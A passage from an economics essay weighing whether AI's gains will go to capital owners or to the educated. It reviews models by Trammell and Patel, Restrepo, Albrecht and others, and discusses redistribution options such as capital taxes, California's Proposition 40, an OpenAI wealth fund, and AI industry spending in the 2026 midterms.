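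This evidence is strong, but it comes from earlier technology. Jones and Tonetti cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the formula's σ, and point out that σ no longer measures how easily capital replaces labour once firms can move whole tasks from people to machines, as AI is meant to let them do. A low elasticity before AI is therefore a poor reason to expect a low one afterwards.

### From unequal wealth to unequal income

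The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, each person's income would be proportional to their wealth, so the income Gini would rise to 0.75.

People own different mixes of assets, and the assets that would gain most from automation are the most concentrated. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for share ownership above 0.9. In the figures they use, the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of listed shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent own 6 per cent and the bottom half own 1 per cent. The Gini would be 0.90 if holdings were equal within each group, but holdings within the top 1 per cent are surely far from equal, which would push it higher. The true figure could be somewhat lower if the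 data leave out workplace retirement accounts, as the Federal Reserve's quarterly series does.

They suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for income after full automation, a number chosen as an illustration, not calculated. A country would have that Gini if 1 per cent of people received 96 per cent of the income, with income split equally within each group. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

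Inequality would settle at that level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same proportion, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses. Suppose one family earns a 10 per cent return each year and reinvests all of it, while another earns 8 per cent and spends half. The first fortune grows by 10 per cent a year and the second by 4. After 50 years, the ratio between them is more than 16 times what it was at the start. In the past, the second family's children could narrow the gap by working, since other people's capital raised their wages.

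New companies also allow new fortunes to displace old ones today, because founders and early employees get much of the gain. Anthropic's engineers became rich this way. If AI systems could found and run companies, those gains would go to whoever owns the systems.

Ordinary investors may also miss the best returns. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell, whom Patel interviewed with the economist Alex Imas in June 2026, thought people could still buy a slice of the whole economy fairly easily, and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long. Anthropic did so on 19 November 2026, but its employees and early backers had made most of their gains before trading began, so a listing only partly addresses the concern.

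Poor countries would have a similar problem. They have been catching up by importing equipment and methods that make their plentiful labour more productive. If production no longer needs labour, Trammell and Patel expect each country's relative income to depend mostly on the capital it already has. Oil and minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income.

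### Why a house or a degree would not help much

Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel think that an ordinary house is close to the worst asset to own in an automated economy. A house can't be used to make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not bid up the price of a family home outside Kansas City. Most of its value comes from the building, which ages, or from being near other people. Land by itself can be so cheap that $411,000, the price of the median American house, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

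The owner could still live in the house, so they would lose mainly relative to people who own shares. Trammell and Patel may also underrate location. People who no longer need to live near a job may still want to live near friends or the sea.

A degree is worse protection, because it pays only through wages and its holder cannot sell it or leave it to a child. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what skills would earn if computers could do all work at some cost and computing power kept growing. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.) Where people and AI do the same work, pay settles at the cost of replacing the person:

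hourly wage = price of a unit of computing × units needed to do an hour of the worker's most demanding task

Suppose a unit of computing costs $1, and replacing an hour of a lawyer's work takes 20 units while an hour of an electrician's takes 40, including the energy to run a robot. The lawyer then earns $20 an hour and the electrician $40. Any remaining pay gap between more and less educated workers comes from differences in computing costs, which may favour either group. Years of study matter only if they taught something that is expensive for a machine to copy.

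In this model, wages stop growing with the economy but do not fall to zero. If all workers together can do as much as 1,000 units of computing, and data centres supply another 1,000, workers receive half of all income. If the data centres grow to 99,000 units, workers' pay stays the same but their share of income falls to 1 per cent. Restrepo proves that total wages would still be at least as high as before AI, since workers could otherwise produce things the old way. That protects workers as a group, but some could lose badly. He accepts that the proof fails if the old way needs land or other scarce resources that the AI economy also uses.

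Even if graduates kept their present wage advantage, it would matter much less to total inequality. In a hypothetical country where 40 per cent of people have degrees and earn 78 per cent more than everyone else, the pay gap is about 36 per cent of the average person's income if wages make up 60 per cent of national income. It falls to about 3 per cent if wages make up 5 per cent. The advantage would still matter a lot to people who own nothing, because wages would be their only income.

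### Albrecht: capital's share could rise and then stop

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will make capital a better substitute for labour and raise its share of income. But he argues that the share need not reach 100 per cent. People keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover the value machines lose each year, plus the 3 to 5 per cent savers want in return for waiting to spend their money. He thinks advanced AI hardware could lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete. New machines would then have to earn about 33 per cent a year, no matter how many already existed. If the return fell below that, people would stop adding capital, perhaps when its share of income was 60 or 80 per cent.

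The constant-elasticity example supports him. With an elasticity of 2 and an initial capital stock worth three years of output, capital at first earns 11.7 per cent a year before depreciation (35 ÷ 3), and the return falls towards a floor of about 4 per cent as machines accumulate. If machines lose 5 per cent of their value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return after depreciation, accumulation stops when capital per worker is 3.75 times its old level. Capital's share is then 51 per cent. Keeping the return above 33 per cent forever would require capital to be about eight times as productive as in this example. Trammell and Patel's conclusion therefore requires machines to become much better or cheaper, as well as easier to substitute for workers.

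They do expect this, since they have in mind robots that build more robots. Obsolescence also reflects progress, because an old chip loses value when a new one does more for the same money. The price of AI chips fell 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 per cent a year, which is close to Albrecht's rate. At that pace, a dollar buys eight times as much computing in under seven years. If progress stopped, machines would lose value only by wearing out, so the hurdle would fall too. Depreciation therefore looks like a weaker obstacle than Albrecht suggests, although land, energy or some other input could still hold returns down.

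Albrecht also says, apparently wrongly, that labour would be worthless if capital could replace it perfectly. The wage does not change in the bottom row of the table, where substitution is perfect, because a worker who does the job of one machine is still worth the cost of that machine.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *Dos Capital* that Albrecht asks how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so. The complaint is fair for the endpoint, but Albrecht is also writing about the decades before it, when both accounts would apply. If the richest 1 per cent receive 40 per cent of capital income and 10 per cent of wages, a rise in capital's share from 35 to 70 per cent increases their share of national income from 20.5 to 31 per cent. Wages would still be 30 per cent of national income and most people's main source of money, so a degree that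 raised a person's wages would still be worth having.

### Thompson: people will still want people

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that customers might prefer to pay a person even if machines could do everything. Farming employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and employs about 1 per cent now, and new kinds of work replaced it, including some that nobody could have imagined, such as podcasting. He expects people to keep wanting human company, performances and art because a human provides them. He also finds Trammell and Patel inconsistent, because they assume that people surrounded by plenty will still resent those who have more, but not that they will still want one another's work.

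Thompson also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if everyone can have everything. Mowshowitz answers that people with no capital and no saleable labour cannot buy even cheap goods unless someone gives them money.

The farming precedent is weak evidence, because former farm workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. The preference for people is harder to dismiss. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild one could keep labour's share high. He supposes that a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods (K) and human services (L) is:

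10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of satisfaction and human services only 1. With one unit of each per person, about 9 per cent of spending goes to human services. If machine-made goods increase to five units per person while human services stay at one, that share rises to 52 per cent. With ten units it is 99 per cent, because people then have almost all the machine-made goods they want.

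Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because inventors keep finding new things for people to want. As Mongolians grew richer, they bought cars and smartphones, though an economist there in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would get enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. The original Coca-Cola had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, because rivals developed many other drinks. Human services also take time, and people will give up more pleasure by spending an evening at a concert as the alternatives improve. Finally, rich people who would rather own more robots than hire more performers will save the most, so their tastes will increasingly determine what the economy produces.

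Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), thinks performers are the wrong test. He includes teaching, care, therapy and hospitality, and counts nearly 50 million American jobs in such fields. When people bid for art prints in one of his experiments, being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 per cent, but of AI-made ones by only 21 per cent. He accepts that labour's share of income may shrink, but expects it to remain substantial.

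The 50 million jobs are less persuasive evidence than the experiment. Many of these jobs exist because no machine can do them yet, so the number does not measure how many customers would pay extra for a person once a machine could do the work. Imas told Patel in June 2026 that nobody has collected the data needed to find out. Trammell said in the same interview that capital's share could rise or fall, though he still thought labour's share was more likely to fall.

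If Thompson and Imas are right, workers would sell attention, warmth and reputation. Some of the jobs Imas lists, such as nursing and therapy, usually require a degree or licence, but childcare and fitness instruction often do not. Education would then explain who gains mainly where credentials restrict entry. Pay could also become very unequal among people with the same schooling. Trammell notes that a few star entertainers could keep labour's share of income up while most people's wages became a tiny part of the economy. That would resemble the inequality Krugman described in 2006, when the biggest winners were highly paid employees.

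### Mowshowitz: owners might not keep their property

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he thinks they leave their most doubtful premises unstated. These are that people will stay in control of AI systems far more capable than they are, that people will remain the main owners of capital, and that governments will respect property claims of any size, even over whole galaxies. If AI systems can own property, the ones that invest best will end up with most of it. If they cannot, it is hard to see how they would trade and run businesses. Thompson similarly finds it odd to imagine such powerful machines still obeying the property laws of 2025.

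Trammell and Patel present their argument as conditional. They explore what follows if Piketty's model of inequality applies to an automated economy, and they name a stable world as one condition for extreme inequality to last. This framing is a reasonable defence of their logic, but it makes the essay less useful as a forecast. The objection is also weaker for the first years of automation than for the distant future, because courts and share registers would probably still work much as they do now in those early years.

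If property rights did fail, neither account would describe who gained. Owning shares would protect people no better than having a degree, and income would go to whoever controlled the machines, or to the machines themselves.

### If some human work stays essential

AI may also do almost all work without doing all of it. Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the scarcest task, or "weak link", limits total output. A builder with free designs, materials and robots can still finish only as many houses as the human inspector approves. More machines make the inspector more valuable, as in the top row of the table, where capital's share shrinks and wages double. In their simulation of AI as a continuation of past automation, weak links hold annual growth to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In another, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer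 industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

New human tasks could have a similar effect on labour's share of income. In a simulation by Wossnig, that share settles at about 60 per cent if new work keeps pace with automation, and at about 40 per cent if no new work appears.

The education account is strongest in this case, because most income would still depend on what people can do. Degrees would gain value if the last scarce tasks were making scientific judgements and taking legal responsibility, but if those tasks were repairing old pipes and lifting frail patients, people with vocational training would gain instead, as Karp predicts.

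The advantage could also end abruptly. Restrepo finds that if AI's abilities, rather than the supply of computing power, limit automation, workers with a skill that AI still lacks can earn a large premium. Once AI can do every task that uses the skill, their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing that could replace them. A student choosing eight years of training would therefore be betting on the order in which AI learns different kinds of work, while a shareholder who owns a little of every company would not have to.

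## What should be redistributed under each account?

The right remedy depends on whether the people who miss out on AI's gains lack education or ownership. If they lack education, governments can help them gain skills, replace part of their lost pay, or remove rules that keep non-graduates out of good jobs. If they lack ownership, governments can tax owners or help more people become owners. Each remedy would work less well if the other account were right.

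| Remedy | Who pays | Who gains most | Weakness if the other account is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees and retraining | Taxpayers, and students who borrow | People who move into better-paid jobs | Wages become a smaller part of all income |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers | People who lose a job and take a worse one | The wealth gap keeps growing |
| Fewer degree and licence rules | Professionals who lose protection | Non-graduates and customers | AI companies may keep the savings |
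| Taxes on capital, wealth or inheritance | Owners at first, perhaps workers later | Whoever receives the revenue | Wages may fall, and pay gaps may remain |
| Public funds and gifts of assets | Existing shareholders | People with few assets | A displaced analyst gets no more than a secure electrician |

### Helping people earn more

More college places would narrow the pay gap by making graduates less scarce. Part of the benefit would go to people who never enrol, since employers would have to compete harder for the remaining non-graduates. The new graduates would bear the risk that demand for them stays as weak as it has been since 2022, in which case they will have borrowed for a shrinking pay premium.

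Retraining is cheaper and quicker than a degree, but results from randomised trials are mixed. The US government tested its main job programmes in 28 local areas by randomly choosing which jobseekers could get money for training. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) found that one-to-one help from staff raised earnings, but adding money for training made no detectable difference within 30 months. Many people in the comparison groups found training by other routes, which made an effect harder to detect.

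Programmes that train people for particular industries have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of several and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. These programmes screen applicants, teach skills that local employers want and help with problems such as childcare. Most of the gain came from moving people into better-paid occupations. These results are encouraging for the education account, but they may not hold for everyone AI displaces, because the programmes chose their participants. The trials also took place before generative AI, and some courses prepared people for computer support jobs that AI can now partly do.

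Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and accept a worse-paid one. An American programme for workers hurt by foreign trade covered half the difference between the old and new wages for people aged 50 and over, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid under $50,000. Someone who went from $48,000 to $38,000 would get $5,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit and found that those old enough to qualify went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years.

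This design helps an experienced accountant whose job disappears, but not a 22-year-old who can't find a first job, because she has no previous wage to insure. The lack of entry-level jobs is so far the clearest sign of harm from AI. A subsidy to employers who hire beginners would address that problem more directly.

Removing degree requirements costs taxpayers almost nothing, but announcing the change does little to change whom managers hire. *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024), by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, reported that removing the requirements had affected fewer than one in 700 American hires. Licence reform has more effect because a licence is a legal barrier. In the earlier example, letting paralegals draft wills with AI would save each client $600, at the lawyer's expense.

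None of these measures gives a care worker any part of the $16 trillion that the richest 1 per cent have gained on shares since 2022. They can also help owners if the ownership account is right. If one company controlled the AI that paralegals need, it could raise its subscription price until most of the $600 went to its shareholders.

### Taxing gains, wealth and inheritance

Most of the wealth that AI has created so far is in assets that have risen in value but have not been sold. ITEP, a Washington tax research group, points out that American income tax does not apply to such gains. If the owner dies without selling, a rule called "step-up in basis" permanently exempts the gain from income tax. Suppose a founder pays $1 for a share that is worth $100 when she dies, and her son sells it for $110. He owes income tax on $10, and nobody pays income tax on the other $99, although estate tax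 may apply.

The Tax Policy Center argues in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that this light treatment of capital matters more than whether Congress creates a special AI tax. In its projections, taxing AI's capital gains at ordinary rates would bring federal debt below its current share of national income. The options it lists include higher rates on capital gains and corporate profits, an end to step-up, and a wealth tax. The Economic Policy Institute favours a wealth tax on the richest 0.1 per cent of households and an inheritance tax with higher rates for larger bequests.

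A wealth tax covers unrealised gains every year, but it takes the smallest share of returns from the investors who do best. A 2 per cent tax takes half the return of someone who earns 4 per cent and a tenth of the return of someone who earns 20 per cent. If AI produces a few spectacular investments, a tax on actual gains will take more than a wealth tax from the people who hold them, and less from people whose shares gained little.

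### California's billionaire tax

Californians voted on a wealth tax in November 2026. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the net worth of every billionaire who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026). It exempted property, pensions and retirement accounts, and set aside 90 per cent of the revenue for health care. Voters rejected it, with 52 per cent against, after opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. They also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

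The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* counted about 250 billionaires in the state with more than $2 trillion between them, so a 5 per cent tax collected in full would have raised roughly $100 billion. According to Reason's *California Billionaire Wealth Tax Would Cost the State $25 Billion* (2026), researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution expected it to raise only about $40 billion and thought the state would eventually lose more than that in income tax. Some billionaires, including Google's founders, had begun cutting ties with the state before the vote.

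How long the state would have stayed ahead depends on how many people would have left for good. The Legislative Analyst put the lost income tax at less than $1 billion a year, so $40 billion would have covered more than 40 years of losses. The California Taxpayers Association, which opposed the measure, cited an estimate of $3.53 to $4.49 billion a year in *Proposition 40 White Paper Describes Wealth Tax Measure's Drafting Errors*. At that rate, $40 billion would have covered about 9 to 11 years.

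A founder may be worth billions without having much cash. Mark Zuckerberg arranged for Meta to help him pay California's proposed wealth tax without giving up his ownership stake, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). But a one-time tax on existing wealth has the economic advantage that nobody can avoid it by saving less in future. That advantage lasts only while people believe the tax will not return, and the measure's supporters were already talking about another vote in 2028.

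If the education account is right, taxing billionaires can still fund training or health care but does not change what a degree is worth. Voters were more willing to tax high incomes than assets. Californians extended a tax increase on individual incomes above $371,000 at the same election, and voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income over $1 million.

### The IMF's 15 per cent tax

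Rockall and colleagues use their British model to test a permanent tax on capital. The tax adds 15 per cent to what firms pay for capital, and the revenue goes to households in equal shares as a basic income. The results below compare the economy with and without the tax, after each technology has had its full effect. Changes in the Gini coefficients are in percentage points.

| Effect of the tax | After earlier automation | After AI |
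|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini, before the basic income | −0.34 | +0.70 |
| Wage Gini, counting the basic income | −3.83 | −3.44 |
| Wealth Gini | −2.12 | −3.74 |
| Output | −15.5% | −26.9% |
| Average wage | −8.7% | −11.8% |

The tax makes pay slightly less equal, so the whole improvement of 3.4 points comes from the basic income. Firms buy less AI, so well-paid workers keep more of their tasks and low-paid workers miss out on some of the growth that AI would have brought. The lowest-income households still gain, because the basic income is worth more to them than the wages they lose, but the average worker is substantially worse off. The tax reverses only about a quarter of the 13.7-point rise in the wealth Gini that AI causes in this version of the model.

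Output falls for two reasons. Machines become more expensive for every firm, so some firms give tasks back to people who do them at a higher true cost. Firms that would have adopted AI also adopt less of it, or none. The second effect is bigger for AI than for earlier automation because AI replaces expensive workers, so firms would otherwise have adopted more of it.

In a simpler textbook economy, where capital receives half of all income and savers require the same return after tax, raising the cost of capital by 15 per cent lowers output by about 13 per cent (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). The simulated loss is twice as large. Most of the difference probably comes from letting firms reverse their decision to adopt AI, and the size of that response depends on the assumption that the cost of adoption falls by 80 per cent.

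The tax also takes more than 15 per cent of profit, because it applies to the full cost of using capital, which includes depreciation in the model that Rockall and colleagues adapted. If a firm pays $120 a year for a machine and $50 of that replaces wear, a 15 per cent charge is $18, or about a quarter of the owner's $70 profit. Ordinary corporate taxes let firms deduct depreciation. The simulation also taxes all capital, old and new, and gives the revenue away instead of spending it on things that would raise output, such as research or training. The tax more than cancels the output gain from AI, leaving output about 12 per cent lower than before AI arrived (1.207 × 0.731 = 0.88).

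The wage figure doesn't fit the others. Total wages equal labour's share of income multiplied by output. With output down 26.9 per cent, labour's share up 1.6 points and the number of workers unchanged, wages should fall by about 25 per cent, but the published fall is 11.8 per cent. The same check reproduces the wage results for the untaxed economy almost exactly, so one of the figures in the tax simulation may be wrong or follow a different definition. The direction of the result is believable, but the 26.9 per cent figure is too unreliable to use as a forecast of how much a real capital tax would reduce output.

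### A global tax, and who would really pay it

Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive capital tax to prevent the extreme concentration of wealth they foresee. They accept that capital taxes are inefficient and expect this one to do more damage than it would today, because growth would then depend on how much people save.

Supporters of a tax on capital want it to be global because capital moves more easily than people. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and, when one raises its tax, sends all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of it after about a decade. If automated factories earn 100 per cent, this will take less than a year. Such factories would not need local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, including the open sea or space. A country that refused to join the tax might soon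 outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it.

Trammell and Patel also consider milder policies. Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5 per cent of world income. Requiring the very rich to spend a minimum amount would slow the growth of their fortunes without being labelled a tax. Trammell and Patel most favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. People seem to care less about what they leave than about what they will spend, and about half of inherited money is left over because someone died earlier than expected. Taxing inheritances should therefore discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive.

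Albrecht objects that co-operation between governments would stop capital from moving but would not stop people from saving less. If savers insist on 4 per cent after tax and a tax takes a fifth of their return, investments must earn 5 per cent before tax. Firms stop buying machines that earn less, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. Owners still get 4 per cent on the capital they keep, so workers bear the tax. He adds that Trammell and Patel's forecast of inequality requires capital to respond strongly to returns, while their tax works only if it responds weakly.

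His argument is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out what happens to the revenue. Take an economy with an output of 100, of which 35 goes to capital and 65 to wages, and an elasticity of substitution of 1. If a tax raises the cost of capital by 10 per cent and savers insist on their old return, wages fall by 5 per cent, or 3.3, and the government collects 3.0. Suppose the average worker earns $60,000 and the government shares the money equally among workers:

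| Annual pay | Lost wages | Payment received | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $1,500 | $2,800 | +$1,300 |
| $60,000 | $3,000 | $2,800 | −$200 |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | $2,800 | −$7,200 |

So Albrecht's claim that the tax would "only hurt workers" is too strong. Much like a flat tax on wages, the tax would hurt well-paid workers and help badly paid ones. It is meant to narrow the ownership gap, but it would mostly narrow the pay gap between lawyers and care workers.

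His assumption that savers always insist on the same return is also extreme. Rockall and colleagues assume a weaker response, and in the short run the amount of capital hardly changes. Some profits may come from market power instead of saving. If an AI company can charge a high price because customers have no alternative, taxing that extra profit need not reduce investment or wages. And once machines do nearly all the work, there are few wages for the tax to reduce, so people without capital would gain from the payments even if the tax slowed growth.

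### Three proposals for advanced AI

Economists writing in 2026 about redistribution under advanced AI disagree mainly about what will be scarce. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect physical machines, including chips and robots, to be scarce. Once AI can direct every task, software is plentiful, so its share of income shrinks towards zero and the owners of the machines receive almost all income. A "token tax" on the text that AI models process might help at first, but it would lose its effect because it taxes software.

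Growiec and colleagues prefer either a tax on machines that pays for a basic income or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the machines themselves. Basic capital grows automatically as the economy accumulates machines, while a government has to keep increasing a basic income. People must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. Both Albrecht and Rockall and colleagues find that taxes reduce output by changing how people save, but Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving decisions out. Their ranking therefore shows which taxes reach the right owners, but gives little indication of how much each would reduce output.

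In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing consumption while AI is replacing labour. A steady consumption tax takes the same share whether people spend now or later, so it does not discourage saving. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they distinguish final services from productive capital. For example, a government could tax an AI tutor that a family pays for, but not the chips a drug company uses in its research.

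The drawback of taxing spending is that very rich people spend little of what they gain. With a 20 per cent tax, someone who earns and spends $50,000 pays $10,000, or a fifth of her income. An owner who gains $1 billion and spends $50 million pays $10 million, or 1 per cent of the gain. Returning the revenue as equal payments would still leave poor people better off, but it would not stop fortunes from growing. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel conclude that a flat consumption tax is efficient in their automated economy, but that a few people would still end up owning all the capital.

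Korinek and Lockwood argue that if AI systems eventually use most of what the economy produces, taxing human consumption would raise too little, so governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. They compare this to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow, and the right rate depends on how much people value the future.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) comes closest to the education account, though it sorts workers by role instead of degree. Pay rises faster than national income for people who build AI, keeps pace for doctors and teachers, and falls for people whose work AI replaces, such as translators and legal clerks. Jackson and Kanik would tax the builders to compensate the people AI replaces. If the aim is only to keep displaced workers from becoming worse off, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because the builders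 become so rich that a small fraction of their pay is enough. If the aim is to share the gains equally, the rate has to keep rising.

Many translators and legal clerks have degrees, so this policy would redistribute among graduates. The model assumes that everyone works the same amount whatever the tax, so redistribution doesn't reduce output by discouraging work. It also assumes that workers make AI without machines, which is hard to reconcile with data centres that cost billions and employ about a hundred people. Shareholders matter in the model only when one company controls AI. Taxing that company's profits then raises enough to compensate everyone only once AI has become much more productive.

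### OpenAI's fund and what it might pay

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper whose ideas it calls "early and exploratory". Several fit the ownership account, including higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Others concern work, including trials of a four-day week without loss of pay (The Decoder) and fast-response safety-net programmes (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026).

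Critics attacked the paper from opposite directions. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that some called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nicastro (2026), writing in the free-market magazine Reason, called its ideas old and failed, but liked the proposal for "portable benefits", which would let people keep health insurance and pensions when they change jobs.

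The largest gap in OpenAI's proposal is where the fund's starting money would come from, which it leaves to policymakers and AI companies to decide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier suggested that companies above a certain size hand over 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, as Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have also argued for taxing AI companies in shares, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

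Suppose the levy covers companies together worth $60 trillion, a little less than the value of the shares and mutual funds that American households held in mid-2026. Suppose also that the companies' value stays constant, the fund pays out 4 per cent of its assets a year, and there are 270 million adults.

| | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's stake in the companies | 2.5% | 22% |
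| Assets | $1.5 trillion | $13.2 trillion |
| Annual payout | $60 billion | $528 billion |
| Dividend per adult | About $220 | About $1,950 |

After ten years, a couple would receive a dividend of about $3,900 a year, which is nearly 5 per cent of the median household's income in 2024 and far too little to live on. The richest 1 per cent would bear about half the cost, since they own about half of the shares. If a new graduate who might have started on $50,000 earns 13 per cent less, as graduates in the most exposed subjects did, she loses $6,500 a year. Her own dividend of about $1,950 would replace less than a third of that.

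Paying in shares is practical because a company does not need cash and the government does not have to work out which profits came from AI. But if shares return 7 per cent a year, a levy of 2.5 per cent takes more than a third of the owners' return. This is a heavy capital tax, so Albrecht's objection applies. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* mentions the Norwegian and Alaskan public funds as models. Both grew out of oil, and taxing oil does not reduce the amount in the ground, but investors facing a heavy levy can decide not to build more data centres.

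If the education account is right and competition makes AI cheap, the fund's dividend could also be smallest just when displaced graduates need it. Investing across the whole market, as OpenAI suggests, reduces this risk because some of the savings from cheap AI would become profits at companies that use it.

A country without large AI companies has fewer owners to tax. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to base companies' contributions to a fund on their sales in each country rather than on where they are registered. Britain could then claim a stake in an American company because British customers use its products, provided the company would rather give up the stake than leave the British market.

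### What helps under both accounts

Taxing capital gains at death is probably the safest of these measures. Under the ownership account, it would tax fortunes that income tax now misses. Under the education account, the revenue could pay for industry-specific training or wage insurance. The harm to wages should also be small, because inheritance taxes seem to discourage saving relatively little.

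Taxing profit and pay at the same rates would also help, because nobody would have to decide how much of a business owner's profit is pay. A car dealer who takes $1 million as profit and a surgeon who takes it as salary would owe the same. The government would keep its revenue if AI moved income from salaries to profits. If AI moved income between professions, those who gained would still owe more under progressive rates.

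Wage insurance and a public fund work better together. The fund pays most when profits are high, and the insurance pays when someone's wage falls, whatever happens to profits. Portable benefits are useful in either case, because people who lose a job would keep their health cover while they retrain, start a business or live on savings.

Stronger competition among AI companies could be another measure that everyone supports, provided the government passes on some of the extra income to the workers AI replaces. Competition lowers prices and limits the fortunes that owners can make. In Jackson and Kanik's model, the lower prices also lead firms to adopt AI faster than they would under a monopoly, which makes the economy richer but the replaced workers poorer.

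## How does AI wealth turn into political power?

Each of these remedies needs a government willing to adopt it, and some of the people who would pay have a lot of money to spend on stopping it. Donors have influence only if they change what a government does, and records of their payments cannot show whether they did. Owners of AI wealth can try to gain influence through campaign money, lobbying, media ownership, threats to leave, and governments' dependence on their companies, and each channel needs its own kind of evidence.

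### Campaign money

Three hundred billionaires and their immediate families gave more than $3 billion to the 2024 federal elections, or 19 per cent of all reported contributions, according to *The Scale of Billionaires' Campaign Donations Is Overwhelming U.S. Politics*, a New York Times analysis by Baker and Rich. The total leaves out gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors. Five presidential elections earlier, before the Supreme Court lifted many limits on campaign money in 2010, the billionaires' share was 0.3 per cent. Krugman cites the 19 per cent figure in *Meet the New Bosses, Worse Than the Old Bosses* (June 2026).

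The 100 richest Americans covered about 0.25 per cent of the cost of federal elections in 2000 and about 7.5 per cent in 2024, according to a Washington Post analysis in the Star Tribune's *How billionaires took over American politics*.

These donors could afford to give far more. Their $3 billion is about 0.15 per cent of what California's billionaires alone own.

Baker and Rich found that the candidate who spends most usually wins. That is weak evidence of influence, because donors prefer candidates who are likely to win. Better evidence would come from similar races in which one candidate unexpectedly received much more money, or from politicians who changed their positions after receiving it. In Nevada, the hotel owner Robert Bigelow put about $12.3 million into committees that heavily backed Joe Lombardo for governor. Lombardo won narrowly and later vetoed bills to limit evictions, an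 issue Bigelow cared about. But a Republican governor might have vetoed them without Bigelow's money.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, gives stronger evidence on access. A political group asked congressional offices for meetings and randomly varied whether it described the attendees as donors or just as constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

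### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not co-ordinate with candidates. The industry's super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

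The industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, funded mainly by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money does not go to elections.

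| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $0.6 million for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
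| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $0.9 million for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
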